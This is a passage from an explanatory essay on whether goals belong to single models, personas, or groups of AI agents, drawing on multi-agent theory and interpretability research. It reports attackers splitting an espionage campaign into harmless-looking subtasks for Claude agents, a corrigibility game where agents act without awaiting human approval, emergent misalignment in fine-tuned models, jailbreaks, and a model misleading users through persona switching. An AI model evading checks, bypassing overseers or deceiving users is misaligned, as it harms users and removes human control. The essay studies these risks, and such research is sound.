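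An observer who saw this shop give away tea every month would say that the group wanted to give away tea. That goal would predict the group's choices until someone reordered the list of promotions. However, an odd number of agents can't produce a voting cycle when the options lie on a line, as prices do, and each agent likes a price less the further it is above or below the agent's favourite.

### Goals that no part represents

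An agent normally has a goal, some understanding of its situation, a way of making plans and the means to carry them out. A person has all of these, but separate systems can also supply them. A company's board makes plans for a legal entity that can't think, and an executor acts on the wishes of someone who has died.

Suppose a shop uses four programs to set the price of its kettles. The first forecasts how many kettles would sell at each price, the second multiplies each forecast by the profit per kettle at that price, the third picks the price with the largest result, and the fourth writes that price into the shop's catalogue. The first program would do the same job for a charity, and the third doesn't represent what the numbers are for. The description "it wants to maximise profit" predicts the whole system's prices very well, but isn't true of any of the four programs.

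The parts of a system need not share the goal of the whole, so inspecting them one at a time could miss that goal. People can exploit this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* mentions hackers who had Anthropic's Claude break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks for other Claude agents to carry out.

Miehling and colleagues argue that a chain of agents can acquire goals that nobody gave it. When one agent splits up a task and hands part of it to another, it sets the other agent's goal. Each agent may be free to choose only how it does its own job, but together they have some freedom over what to pursue. As the chain gets longer, the user's request constrains each new subgoal less. For example, "raise the margin" might turn into "find out what our rivals pay for their kettles", and then into "get into the wholesaler's order system".

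Miehling and colleagues also suggest how simple parts could form a more capable agent. Agents that make predictions and test them with tools might build a causal model of their surroundings, and agents that tell one another how confident they are might catch mistakes that each would miss alone. They take these mechanisms largely from psychology and neuroscience, and acknowledge that the mechanisms don't operate automatically. Their argument is a good reason to look for goals at the level of the group, but it is just as easy to imagine the original goal being lost along a long chain of agents.

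### A test for treating several agents as one

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives an exact condition for treating a group as a single agent. It uses a detailed description of the system, a simple one in which the group is a single decision-maker, and a dictionary that translates changes in the first into changes in the second. The simple description is valid if it gives the right probabilities for what happens after any change that the dictionary covers. The group is a collective agent if, in a valid simple description, it responds rationally to some goal. Its behaviour must also change in at least some circumstances, which excludes trivial goals.

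They apply this to Kenton and colleagues' actor-critic system, in which neither part has reward itself as its goal. They prove that, for a single decision, the system can still validly be treated as one agent that maximises reward. However the world assigns rewards, a good critic will predict them accurately, and an actor that follows accurate predictions will choose the action with the highest reward. Leaving out the critic therefore doesn't change how the system's actions depend on the world. But the simpler description can't represent what would happen if someone tampered with the critic, so anyone worried about tampering needs the description that includes it.

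Another of their theorems shows that if each part would behave the same way whatever changed elsewhere, the whole isn't a collective agent either, as long as the simple description keeps all the information on which the group acts. Four sellers with fixed pricing rules could produce prices that look like collusion, but they would not form an agent in this sense.

The rule for combining members' opinions also matters. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their own country should pollute. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution but were harmed by the world's total. The researchers then changed individual citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as an agent with a goal.

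| Voting rule | Prediction error, countries as agents | Error if we assume nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for the cost their vote imposes on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The same kind of population behaved like five agents under either of the first two rules, but not when random citizens decided. The bad result for random citizens is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because any single forecast will do badly when a lottery settles the outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as an illustration and chose its assumptions for simplicity. Still, it gives a way to measure how far a group is one agent, and researchers could use the same method on a team of LLM agents by editing their prompts instead of citizens' preferences.

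### Mergers that every member endorses

A group can behave like one agent even if some of its members would be better off outside it. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) ask when agents can merge so that each of them gains.

They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and assume that it favours the outcomes it expects. If agent i gives outcome o the probability P_i(o), its welfare when o happens is log P_i(o). There are two standard ways to merge such agents. A linear pool averages their probabilities. A logarithmic pool multiplies them, after raising each to the power of that agent's weight, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

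P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × …

where the weights β₁, β₂ and so on add up to 1. An agent endorses the merger if it expects more welfare from the merged distribution than from its own. The following example uses their construction with two equally weighted agents and three possible kettle prices.

| | £36 | £38 | £41 | Expected welfare of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 10% | 89.9% | 0.1% | −0.33 |
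| Agent 2 alone | 0.1% | 89.9% | 10% | −0.33 |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.1% | 97.8% | 1.1% | −0.20 |
| Linear pool | 5.05% | 89.9% | 5.05% | −0.56 |

Both agents gain from the logarithmic pool. Multiplying the probabilities gives each agent something close to a veto, so the probabilities of £36 and £41 fall nearly to zero and the price both agents favour becomes almost certain. Averaging leaves each agent with a one-in-twenty chance of the price it most dislikes.

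Lee and colleagues prove that whenever there are at least three outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit every member, for suitably chosen agents. With only two outcomes, two agents that differ can't both benefit. The pooled probability always lies between theirs, and an agent benefits only if the pool gives a higher probability than it does to the outcome it already thinks more likely. If one agent assigns a price cut a probability of 60% and the other 90%, the pooled probability is below 90%, so the second agent loses. If the two agents favor different outcomes, both lose.

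A linear pool can't make some members better off without making others worse off, however many outcomes there are. Averaging different distributions always adds uncertainty, which makes the weighted total of the members' gains negative. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to picking a dictator at random. They also show that some agents can't merge in a way that benefits them all, whatever their weights. An agent made of smaller agents can also gain from a merger while one of its parts loses, so the whole can endorse a merger that some of its parts don't.

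The theory depends heavily on the assumption that agents favour what they expect, but a forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance may be hoping for sun. Lee and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that developers train language models to maximise log-probabilities. But training rewards a model for giving high probability to text that somebody wrote, which is different from the model favouring the outcomes it expects.

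Another theorem by Lee and colleagues supports the redescription claim. Any agent that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of different subagents, in infinitely many ways. We can't determine from the agent's behaviour alone which of these sets of subagents is the real one, or whether any is. Lee and colleagues accept that the subagents in their theory need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained network.

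### Agents that defer alone but not together

AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask whether a team of corrigible agents is itself corrigible.

They begin with a single agent that can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Acting is worth some amount u, which the agent doesn't know, and being off is worth 0. The person knows u but makes mistakes, approving bad actions now and then and blocking some good ones. Suppose the agent's beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a number β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent then does at least as well by waiting as by anything else exactly when

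|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

The agent defers if it is unsure enough about the value of its action, and it is less willing to defer to a less reliable supervisor.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that, with two agents, the value of both acting depends on what each action would be worth alone. The agents choose at the same time whether to act, wait or switch off. The team counts as corrigible if it meets two conditions. First, everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent would gain by changing only its own choice. Second, no agent strictly prefers acting or switching off to waiting in any equilibrium.

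If the combined value of the two actions is the sum of their separate values, the team is corrigible exactly when both members are. The other agent's action adds the same amount to the value of acting, waiting and switching off, so it doesn't affect how they compare, and each agent faces the same choice it would face alone. The proof holds for any beliefs and any number of agents.

This can fail when the joint value isn't the sum of the separate values. In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit for a single agent is 0.5, so each would wait if the other were switched off.

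If both agents wait, the first expects 0.39 and the second 0.40. But the first expects 0.41 if it launches its campaign while the second waits. Once the first launches, the second also prefers launching (0.10) to waiting (0.03), and the first would then do worse by going back to waiting (−0.18 instead of −0.10). In the only equilibrium where each agent makes a definite choice, both launch without asking, and each expects less than if both had waited.

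Each agent's decision depends on how much its action adds, given what the other is doing. If the second campaign is running anyway, launching the first adds 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂, because it takes money away from a campaign that the first agent expects to do badly. This quantity has a mean of about 0.38 and a variance of 0.32, so the limit for waiting is only 0.16.

The two agents and the manager all want the firm to profit. The agents disagree only about which campaign will bring that profit, so a common goal isn't enough to make the team defer. Agreement about the facts isn't always enough either. In another example, running both actions together brings a bonus. If the bonus is 0.15 and both agents expect each action to be worth 0.4, then each action adds 0.55 once the other is under way. This is over the limit of 0.5, so it is an equilibrium for both agents to act.

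The advertising example is very close to the limit, but Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure for many other ways of combining values. Their agents can't talk to each other, though real ones often can. Talking might help most in a hypothetical case from an earlier version of the paper, where two countries' AI systems have detected a cyber threat. Both countries get a payoff of 6 if both systems wait and 3 if both act, and either outcome is an equilibrium. Whether the systems wait depends on what each expects the other to do, so testing them separately would not show what they would do together.

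### When the whole does inherit a goal

The best-known theorem on the other side comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In 1955 he considered a group whose members all rank uncertain prospects by their expected utility, using the same probabilities. If the group ranks prospects by expected utility too, and is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

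U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + constant

The proof starts from the requirement that the group be indifferent between two prospects if each member's expected utility is the same for both. This means the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. For each member and for the group, the utility of a coin toss between two prospects is the average of the utilities of those prospects. The function that takes the members' utilities to the group's therefore preserves averages, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

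A group that meets Harsanyi's conditions inherits all its goals from its members. If one agent cares about profit margin and another about customer ratings, the group cares only about some combination of the two. It can't also want to ruin a rival as an end in itself. If all the members have the same goal, and the group prefers whatever they all prefer, then the group has that goal too.

But the theorem assumes that the group has consistent preferences, which the three agents choosing a promotion lacked as a group. Majority voting ignores how strongly each agent prefers one promotion to another, whereas adding up their utilities would have produced a consistent ranking. Adding up utilities probably also explains the best result in the pollution simulation. The rule that charges voters for the costs they impose picks the outcome with the highest total utility, and in that simulation the total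 has the same mathematical form as one citizen's utility.

The shared probabilities are also essential. Suppose one agent wants to sell more kettles and expects a price cut to increase sales. Another wants to sell fewer because stock is low, and expects a price cut to reduce sales. Both favour the cut, but only because they disagree about its effect. A group that combined their beliefs and goals might have no reason to cut the price.

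Some real systems come close to meeting these conditions. When several copies of a model receive the same prompt and vote on one yes-or-no question, they share the same weights, instructions and information, and the vote has no separate premises to contradict. Lee and colleagues point out that a system that averages two models' logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities, is exactly a logarithmic pool. A product that picks one of its models at random to answer each request is more like a linear pool.

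In a coding tool where a lead agent hands out subtasks, all the agents serve the same user, but each sees only some of the files. Dividing up the information is often the reason for having several agents. The values of their actions also don't simply add up, since two edits that work separately can break a program together. The lead agent can make up for much of this by reading all the results and making the final decision, in which case the goal of the whole is mostly the lead agent's. Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* that automated multi-agent workflows can solve complex tasks but often fail, and they treat these failures as a form of misalignment that emerges in the system.

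The four kettle sellers are furthest from Harsanyi's conditions, even if all their assistants run on the same model, because each assistant works for a different owner and has private information. If they met the conditions, the group's goal would be a weighted sum of the four sellers' profits, which is what a cartel maximises. The regulator can check for this goal, because a group that had it would let the seller with the lowest costs make most of the sales, even if another seller's profits suffered. If each assistant instead gives up sales only when it would otherwise face a price war, four separate goals are enough to explain the £41 price.

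## Evidence from inside the model

Behaviour alone doesn't identify the parts of an agent, but researchers can also examine and change a neural network's computation. They mostly use probes and steering. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that reads information, such as whether a statement is true, from the network's internal activity. In steering, researchers alter that activity while the network runs to see whether the output changes.

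At each token, the network's activity is a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space, which researchers call features, correspond to things people recognise, such as rabbits or sarcasm. A probe measures how far the point lies along a direction, and steering moves the point forward or back along that direction.

### Whether a single pass has a goal

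The smallest unit in which to look for a goal is one forward pass. On one view, each pass has the goal of predicting the next token. On another, a pass has no goal and only carries out one step of a plan that takes many passes to complete.

The first view starts from how developers train these networks. In pre-training, the first main phase, they adjust the weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

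which is small when the network gives a high probability to each token that really came next. But this formula describes how developers selected the weights. Whether the finished network represents anything about prediction is a separate question. A firm that hires people for their exam results doesn't necessarily end up with staff who want to pass exams.

The formula also gives less support to the idea of one goal per pass than it seems to. It adds up the errors over a whole text, and the network can use what it computes at one token when it processes later ones. Training therefore reinforces a computation at the tenth token that helps predict the twentieth, even if it doesn't help predict the eleventh. The formula measures those errors against an original text, and there is none when the kettle agent writes its report.

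Still, a network could be able to prepare for later tokens but never do so. It might choose each word of a poem to fit the words before it, and select a rhyme only at the end of the line.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expected to find this kind of improvisation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how the model produced this line, they built a second model that imitates parts of the first using 30 million features, few of them active at once. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

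Lindsey and colleagues then changed these features in the original model. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit". The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features for comparisons. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, changing these features had an effect only at the line break.

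This is good evidence of a plan, but the example may not be typical. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed the features. Overall, the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word has two effects. The representation must cause the model to produce that word, which they call forward planning, and to write something beforehand that prepares for it, which they call backward planning. Reading the later word off the network's activity with a probe isn't enough. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict its output a long way ahead, but counting in twos requires no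 plan.

Hanna and Ameisen tested models from the Qwen-3 family with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. One task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", where "an" is right only because of the word after it. Only the largest models reliably got "an" right. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and switching such features off made "an" less likely. Multiplying their activations by five helped models that had got the article wrong. This meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning, although the model plans only one word ahead.

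Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another poem, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. Without this change, the largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. The replacement also altered the earlier words of the second line, but these didn't prepare for the new rhyme, since a model with the replaced features was just as likely to produce that rhyme after the original words as after the altered ones. So these models keep track of a rhyme but seldom choose the words before it to lead up to it.

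Models of similar size also differ. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the line break can change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. All these models are small or old by current standards. Planning increased with size in Hanna and Ameisen's tests, so today's largest models probably plan more.

When a model does plan, the goal of ending on "rabbit" does not fit any single pass well. The pass at the line break outputs "His", and the pass that outputs "rabbit" uses a choice made earlier. The goal better fits the series of passes that wrote the line, because it predicts the line as a whole, including the word "like".

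### What later passes inherit

In *Where is the Mind?*, the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin use the rabbit example to answer Birch, who holds that little more than a written transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next. Their answer depends on how attention works. At each token, every attention layer computes a value, which is a list of numbers that encodes information about the token in its context, and a key, which works as an index to that information. The system stores both in what engineers call the KV cache. At a later token, the layer computes a query q, compares it with the key k of every earlier token, and adds up their values v:

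information added = Σ wₛvₛ, where wₛ ∝ exp(q · kₛ / √d)

Here s runs over the tokens so far and d is the dimension of a key. The better a key matches the query, the more its value contributes to the output.

Beckmann and Butlin call these connections attention streams. Llama 3 70B has eight sets of keys and values per token in each of its 80 layers, so the prediction at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 streams from the 100 earlier tokens. Each stream carries 128 numbers. The streams give the passes that write the second line access to the "rabbit" features from the line break. Beckmann and Butlin think such features perform the main functions of an intention, because they form before the action, guide it, and represent its outcome.

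Birch could reply that the cache only saves time. If the system deleted it, the same model could rebuild it from the transcript with only tiny differences, as regularly happens when a conversation moves to another server. The transcript and the weights therefore determine what is in the cache. But the cache's contents include a plan that doesn't appear anywhere in the text, so more information connects the steps than the transcript shows.

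The cache also makes it less clear where a pass ends. Without a cache, the network would process the whole text again for every new token, so each pass would compute "rabbit" at the line break and use it later in the text. With a cache, one pass computes it and later passes reuse the stored result. The model writes the same line either way, so whether the plan spans several passes or sits inside each one depends on whether engineers use a cache to save computing time.

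Beckmann and Butlin use the same facts to argue against Chalmers's thread, the unit that continues when a product changes models in the middle of a conversation. A model's keys and values work only with its own weights, so the new model can't use the old cache. It has to process the transcript from the beginning and build its own. Suppose the change comes just after "His hunger". The first model planned to end the line with "rabbit", but the second might form a different plan and write "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation contains two minds in succession, one for each virtual instance. When the same model continues on another server, by contrast, it recreates the same plan.

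This is a good argument about plans that haven't yet been written down, but it is weaker for goals stated in the text. If the kettle agent's prompt includes "protect the margin", both models receive the instruction, and attributing the margin goal to the thread may predict prices well both before and after the change of model. Beckmann and Butlin also assume that mental states are representations with the right role, so that replacing the representations largely replaces the mind. For an interpretationist, replacing the representations would matter only if the behaviour changed too.

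### Characters as directions

A plan for one line of verse is short-lived, but the values that last through a conversation seem to belong to personas, the stable characters that a model can adopt. Jan Betley found the most striking evidence for this by accident. While training a model to write insecure code for an unrelated experiment, he asked it about its values, and it described itself as misaligned.

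In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with security holes. The model began to behave badly in ways unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary (2026), it gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. (*Where is the Mind?* gives 50% rather than 20%.) Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

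*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) points out that the effect did not appear when the code was secure or when the training data presented insecure code as educational. So the security holes alone don't explain it, and it seems to matter what sort of character would put them there without being asked.

Beckmann and Butlin argue that training on thousands of pieces of code can't have taught a model what to say about politics or dinner guests, so the material must already have been in the weights, and training made it easier to reach. Several groups have found directions in models' activity, known as persona vectors, that seem to work this way. Pushing a model's activity along the "evil" direction produces misaligned answers, and pushing it the opposite way suppresses them. Wang and colleagues found that the feature with the most control over emergent misalignment in GPT-4o was also active on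 quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged each model's network activity for each role and looked for the directions along which these averages varied most. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

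In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as consultant and reviewer, with the default Assistant close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues tracked the models along this axis during conversations and found that they stayed near the Assistant when they helped with code or editing, but drifted away when a user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. When the researchers kept activity along the axis from falling below a typical level, harmful answers to one kind of jailbreak fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability.

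Beckmann and Butlin propose two further units based on this research. An instance-persona is the part of one conversation during which a single persona is active. If a chat begins with the Assistant and drifts into a character like Chalmers's "Aura", it contains two instance-personas but only one virtual instance. A model-persona is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produces a given persona wherever it appears, so every conversation with Aura on that model would involve the same mind. They imagine a user who loses an account, starts again with the same model and gets Aura to reappear. It seems natural to say that the user has recovered the old companion, at least to some extent.

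Both units are better candidates for owning goals than a whole conversation, because a persona's values fit together and a whole conversation's may not. But they have opposite problems with memory. A new persona partway through a conversation inherits everything in the cache, including its predecessor's plans, while two conversations with the same model-persona share no memories. The model-persona suits the kettle agent better because the same Assistant turns up every day, although it starts each morning with an empty context and has to learn about the margin again from the prompt.

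In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin tested whether the cache helps to maintain a persona. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had adopted the persona Aura and shifted the stored keys and values for its past replies slightly towards the Assistant persona, without changing the text. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited model always called itself a language model.

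The model-persona view also needs personas to have boundaries, because otherwise there would be no way to say which conversations involve the same persona. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a model's activity tends to settle into certain regions that are hard to leave, and they see partial evidence for Assistant, evil and Aura regions. But Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depended mostly on the user's latest message and less on its previous position. If a region were hard to leave, the previous position should matter a lot.

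### Whose preferences a probe measures

Persona vectors show which character is active. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for something closer to a goal, a representation of how much the model likes a task. They offered two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and let them choose which to do. From the choices they calculated a score for each task, and then fitted a probe to predict the scores:

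predicted score = w · x + b

where x is the network's activity at the end of the task description and w is the direction they were looking for. On new tasks, the predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the real scores in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The direction also affected Gemma's choices. When they added it to the activity for one task and subtracted it from the other, the chance that Gemma chose the first task was about 99%. With the signs reversed, it was about 1%.

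The researchers fitted the probe to the default Assistant and also tested it on other characters. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless version on the same topic and inserted an answer to each. With the Assistant, the probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower on average. With a prompt that made Gemma play an evil character, it scored them 1.15 points higher. The scores from a similar probe, fitted to a separate model that only encodes the content of text, did not reverse, so the wording of the conversation probably doesn't explain the change.

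The reversal is informative because a probe fitted to the Assistant could have kept tracking the Assistant's preferences, whoever was speaking. The evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, so such a probe should have predicted them worse than chance. The actual probe's predictions correlated with the evil character's preferences at +0.24, which is weak but has the right sign. Steering along the same direction also changed the choices of every persona tested.

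Behaviour already showed that an evil character wants different things from a helpful one. Gilg and colleagues add that the same direction seems to represent the preferences of whichever character the model is playing. This bears more directly than the other findings on whose goal is being measured. Someone who probes a model in an ordinary chat and reports that "the model dislikes writing phishing emails" has measured the Assistant's dislike. When the model plays another character, the same probe on the same weights can give the opposite result.

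If the model had its own preferences beneath its personas, part of the ranking should stay the same when the persona changes. Gilg and colleagues looked for a shared tendency of this kind across personas and found no clear sign of one. This favours attributing the preferences to the persona rather than the model. However, it also makes model-personas harder to tell apart. If the Assistant and the evil character use much of the same machinery with different settings, their supposedly separate mechanisms are largely the same.

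The redescription claim still applies, since we can treat the persona prompt as an outside input and say that the model always prefers whatever the current character would prefer. The probe's scores fit either description. Gilg and colleagues found that steering can make the model choose a task that goes against the persona prompt, which is evidence against a cruder version of the claim, in which the direction only tracks obedience to that prompt.

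The result may not hold for every persona or model. Most of these personas came from prompts. When the researchers compared the Assistant with a version of Qwen trained to be sadistic, a probe fitted to either one did not work on the other. They suggest that a smaller model such as Gemma may have to use shared representations for its characters, while a larger one can keep them separate.

### Whether anything stands behind the character

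*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general account of these findings. During pre-training, a network learns to simulate the many people and characters whose words appear in its training text. Post-training, which turns the network into a product, then refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this account, the network predicts text, and wanting to help is a trait of the character it simulates. The paper compares the network to an author, who can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone.

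It is unclear how much of an AI system's behaviour can be explained by the Assistant, the character that the network plays. At one extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only when that serves them. At the other, the network has no goals and simply runs the character, as an operating system runs a program. In between, post-training might create a simple "router" that chooses which character to run, and its choices could serve a goal that none of the characters has.

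They give an example with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to run a version of Alice who lies, or it might run Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob truthfully says that he doesn't know. In the second case, the system as a whole misleads the user but no character is lying, so a probe for dishonest characters might find nothing wrong. The variety claim, that different units have different goals, would then hold inside one network.

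One of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes in the user's turn. They wrote an unfinished message in which a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they will give it a dice problem if a coin lands heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. When the model continued the user's sentence about how the coin landed, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The effect appeared across many versions of the test, including ones that swapped heads and tails. Before post-training, the same network was usually close to even between the two outcomes.

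Marks and colleagues point out that each side can explain this. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences as its own, or the character's traits may be leaking into everything the network writes. The network may also have learned to predict stories in which things go the Assistant's way. One could try to tell these explanations apart by first giving the model an evil persona. If the coin then favoured the poisoning request, the preference would belong to whichever character was active. If it still favoured the dice problem, that would be some evidence for a preference underneath the characters, of the kind that Gilg and colleagues didn't find.

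### What probing and steering leave open

A probe alone shows only that information is present. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes places in a network where a probe can read a coming rhyme from places where replacing the activity changes the rhyme. A more accurate probe does not necessarily find a better direction for steering. Gilg and colleagues' probe predicted preferences even better in Qwen than in Gemma, but with the methods they tried, steering along its direction in Qwen had no effect comparable to that in Gemma.

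A failed steering experiment isn't conclusive either. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the best directions for reading a concept can be weak for steering, because they point largely away from the average difference between activity with the concept and activity without it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes layers where a concept is present but steering on it has no effect, although steering works in later layers.

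When both tools succeed, as in Gemma, they show that a representation exists and helps to cause the behaviour, but not who has the goal. Suppose researchers found a direction in the kettle agent's network that was active whenever it raised a price, and that pushing along this direction raised prices further. The direction might encode a goal the model has in every conversation, a goal the Assistant has in this one, or the shop owner's goal, which an obedient system also has to represent. Pushing along it would raise prices in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the owner's instructions or the persona and see whether the direction still led to high prices.

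A larger unit may have a goal even if researchers find no trace of it in the network. Part of what makes the kettle agent raise its prices over several weeks is stored in a spreadsheet, which has no activations to probe.

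## Behavioural tests of goals over an episode

Researchers can look for the goals of a larger unit by watching what it does over a whole episode. They usually put a goal in the prompt, let the agent act until it finishes, and check how well its actions fit that goal.

### Not trying and not succeeding

To tell a lack of effort from a lack of skill, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* uses toy blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every reading had a typical error of about 10%. In a separate task, the model only had to work out the height of one block, which showed how accurate it could be. From those results, the researchers simulated the towers that each model would have built if it had used all its skill, and gave it the score

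GD = (actual height − random height) / (full-skill height − random height)

The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, so two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model's skill would let it build towers of 16.2 cm and its towers average 15.9 cm, it scores (15.9 − 15)/(16.2 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its skill allows.

Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a bigger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

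So "it wants to know the height" can describe a short episode well but describe a longer episode that includes the same work less well. But the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that how hard a model tries is partly a property of the model. The researchers scored only the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may also have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once may be pursuing both the goal in the prompt and the goal of being brief quite competently.

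### Changing the world around the agent

The grid experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* holds the goal fixed and changes the surroundings of an agent running on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to how well the agent moved. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

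The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model may associate keys with progress because keys signify progress in games. The description "it wants to reach the goal square" still predicts nearly everything the agent does, but a small part fits a different goal that nobody gave it.

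They also looked inside the network to see whether the agent's mistakes came from a wrong idea of where things were. A probe that reconstructed the grid from the network's activity got about 70% of the squares right. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, about 58% were right on the reconstructed one. This is some evidence that the agent was heading for the goal even when it went the wrong way. But the real grid predicted the agent's moves better overall (87% against 82.5%), so the reconstruction can't be exactly what the agent was acting on.

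Another probe tried to predict the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activity just before the model's written reasoning, and 66.5% from activity just after it. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe was more accurate with the earlier activity, although it got all of the first five right only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The passes just before the agent acts therefore seem to contain more about the next step and less about the route, which is a reason to attribute the goal to the episode and not to any one pass. The evidence that these representations cause the behaviour is weak, because replacing the activity changed the agent's choices only when the researchers did it in every layer at once, and only at certain tokens.

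### How much of a run an observer needs

All of these researchers knew the goal before they started. Someone who has to infer it may need to see most of the run, as Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, found with simulated pedestrians. Each pedestrian walked to one of 24 destinations and might wrongly believe that some of them were closed. One of the observers they tested used Bayes' rule:

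P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × P(path so far | goal)

The observer estimated the first term on the right from the pedestrian's earlier trips and the second from the fact that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route. Doering and colleagues consider this observer close to the best possible. Although the pedestrian had the same destination throughout the walk, the observer identified it correctly only 34.8% of the time after seeing half of the path, 67.7% after seeing nine-tenths, and 93.1% after seeing all of it.

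The conditions were also unusually easy, because the observer knew all 24 candidate goals and each pedestrian had a single goal and a sensible way of reaching it. An observer of the kettle agent has no list of candidate goals. On the first evening, a price of "38" fits pleasing the owner, raising the margin and copying last year's price equally well. A few more weeks of prices would help, provided the agent's goal stays the same throughout.

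### When the goal changes during the run

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents drift from their assigned goals over an episode. They had four models manage a simulated share portfolio, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Emails and news articles then pushed the agent towards the other goal without telling it to switch. If an undisturbed agent put 80% of its budget into shares that fitted its instructions and an agent under pressure put in 60%, the drift score would be 0.2.

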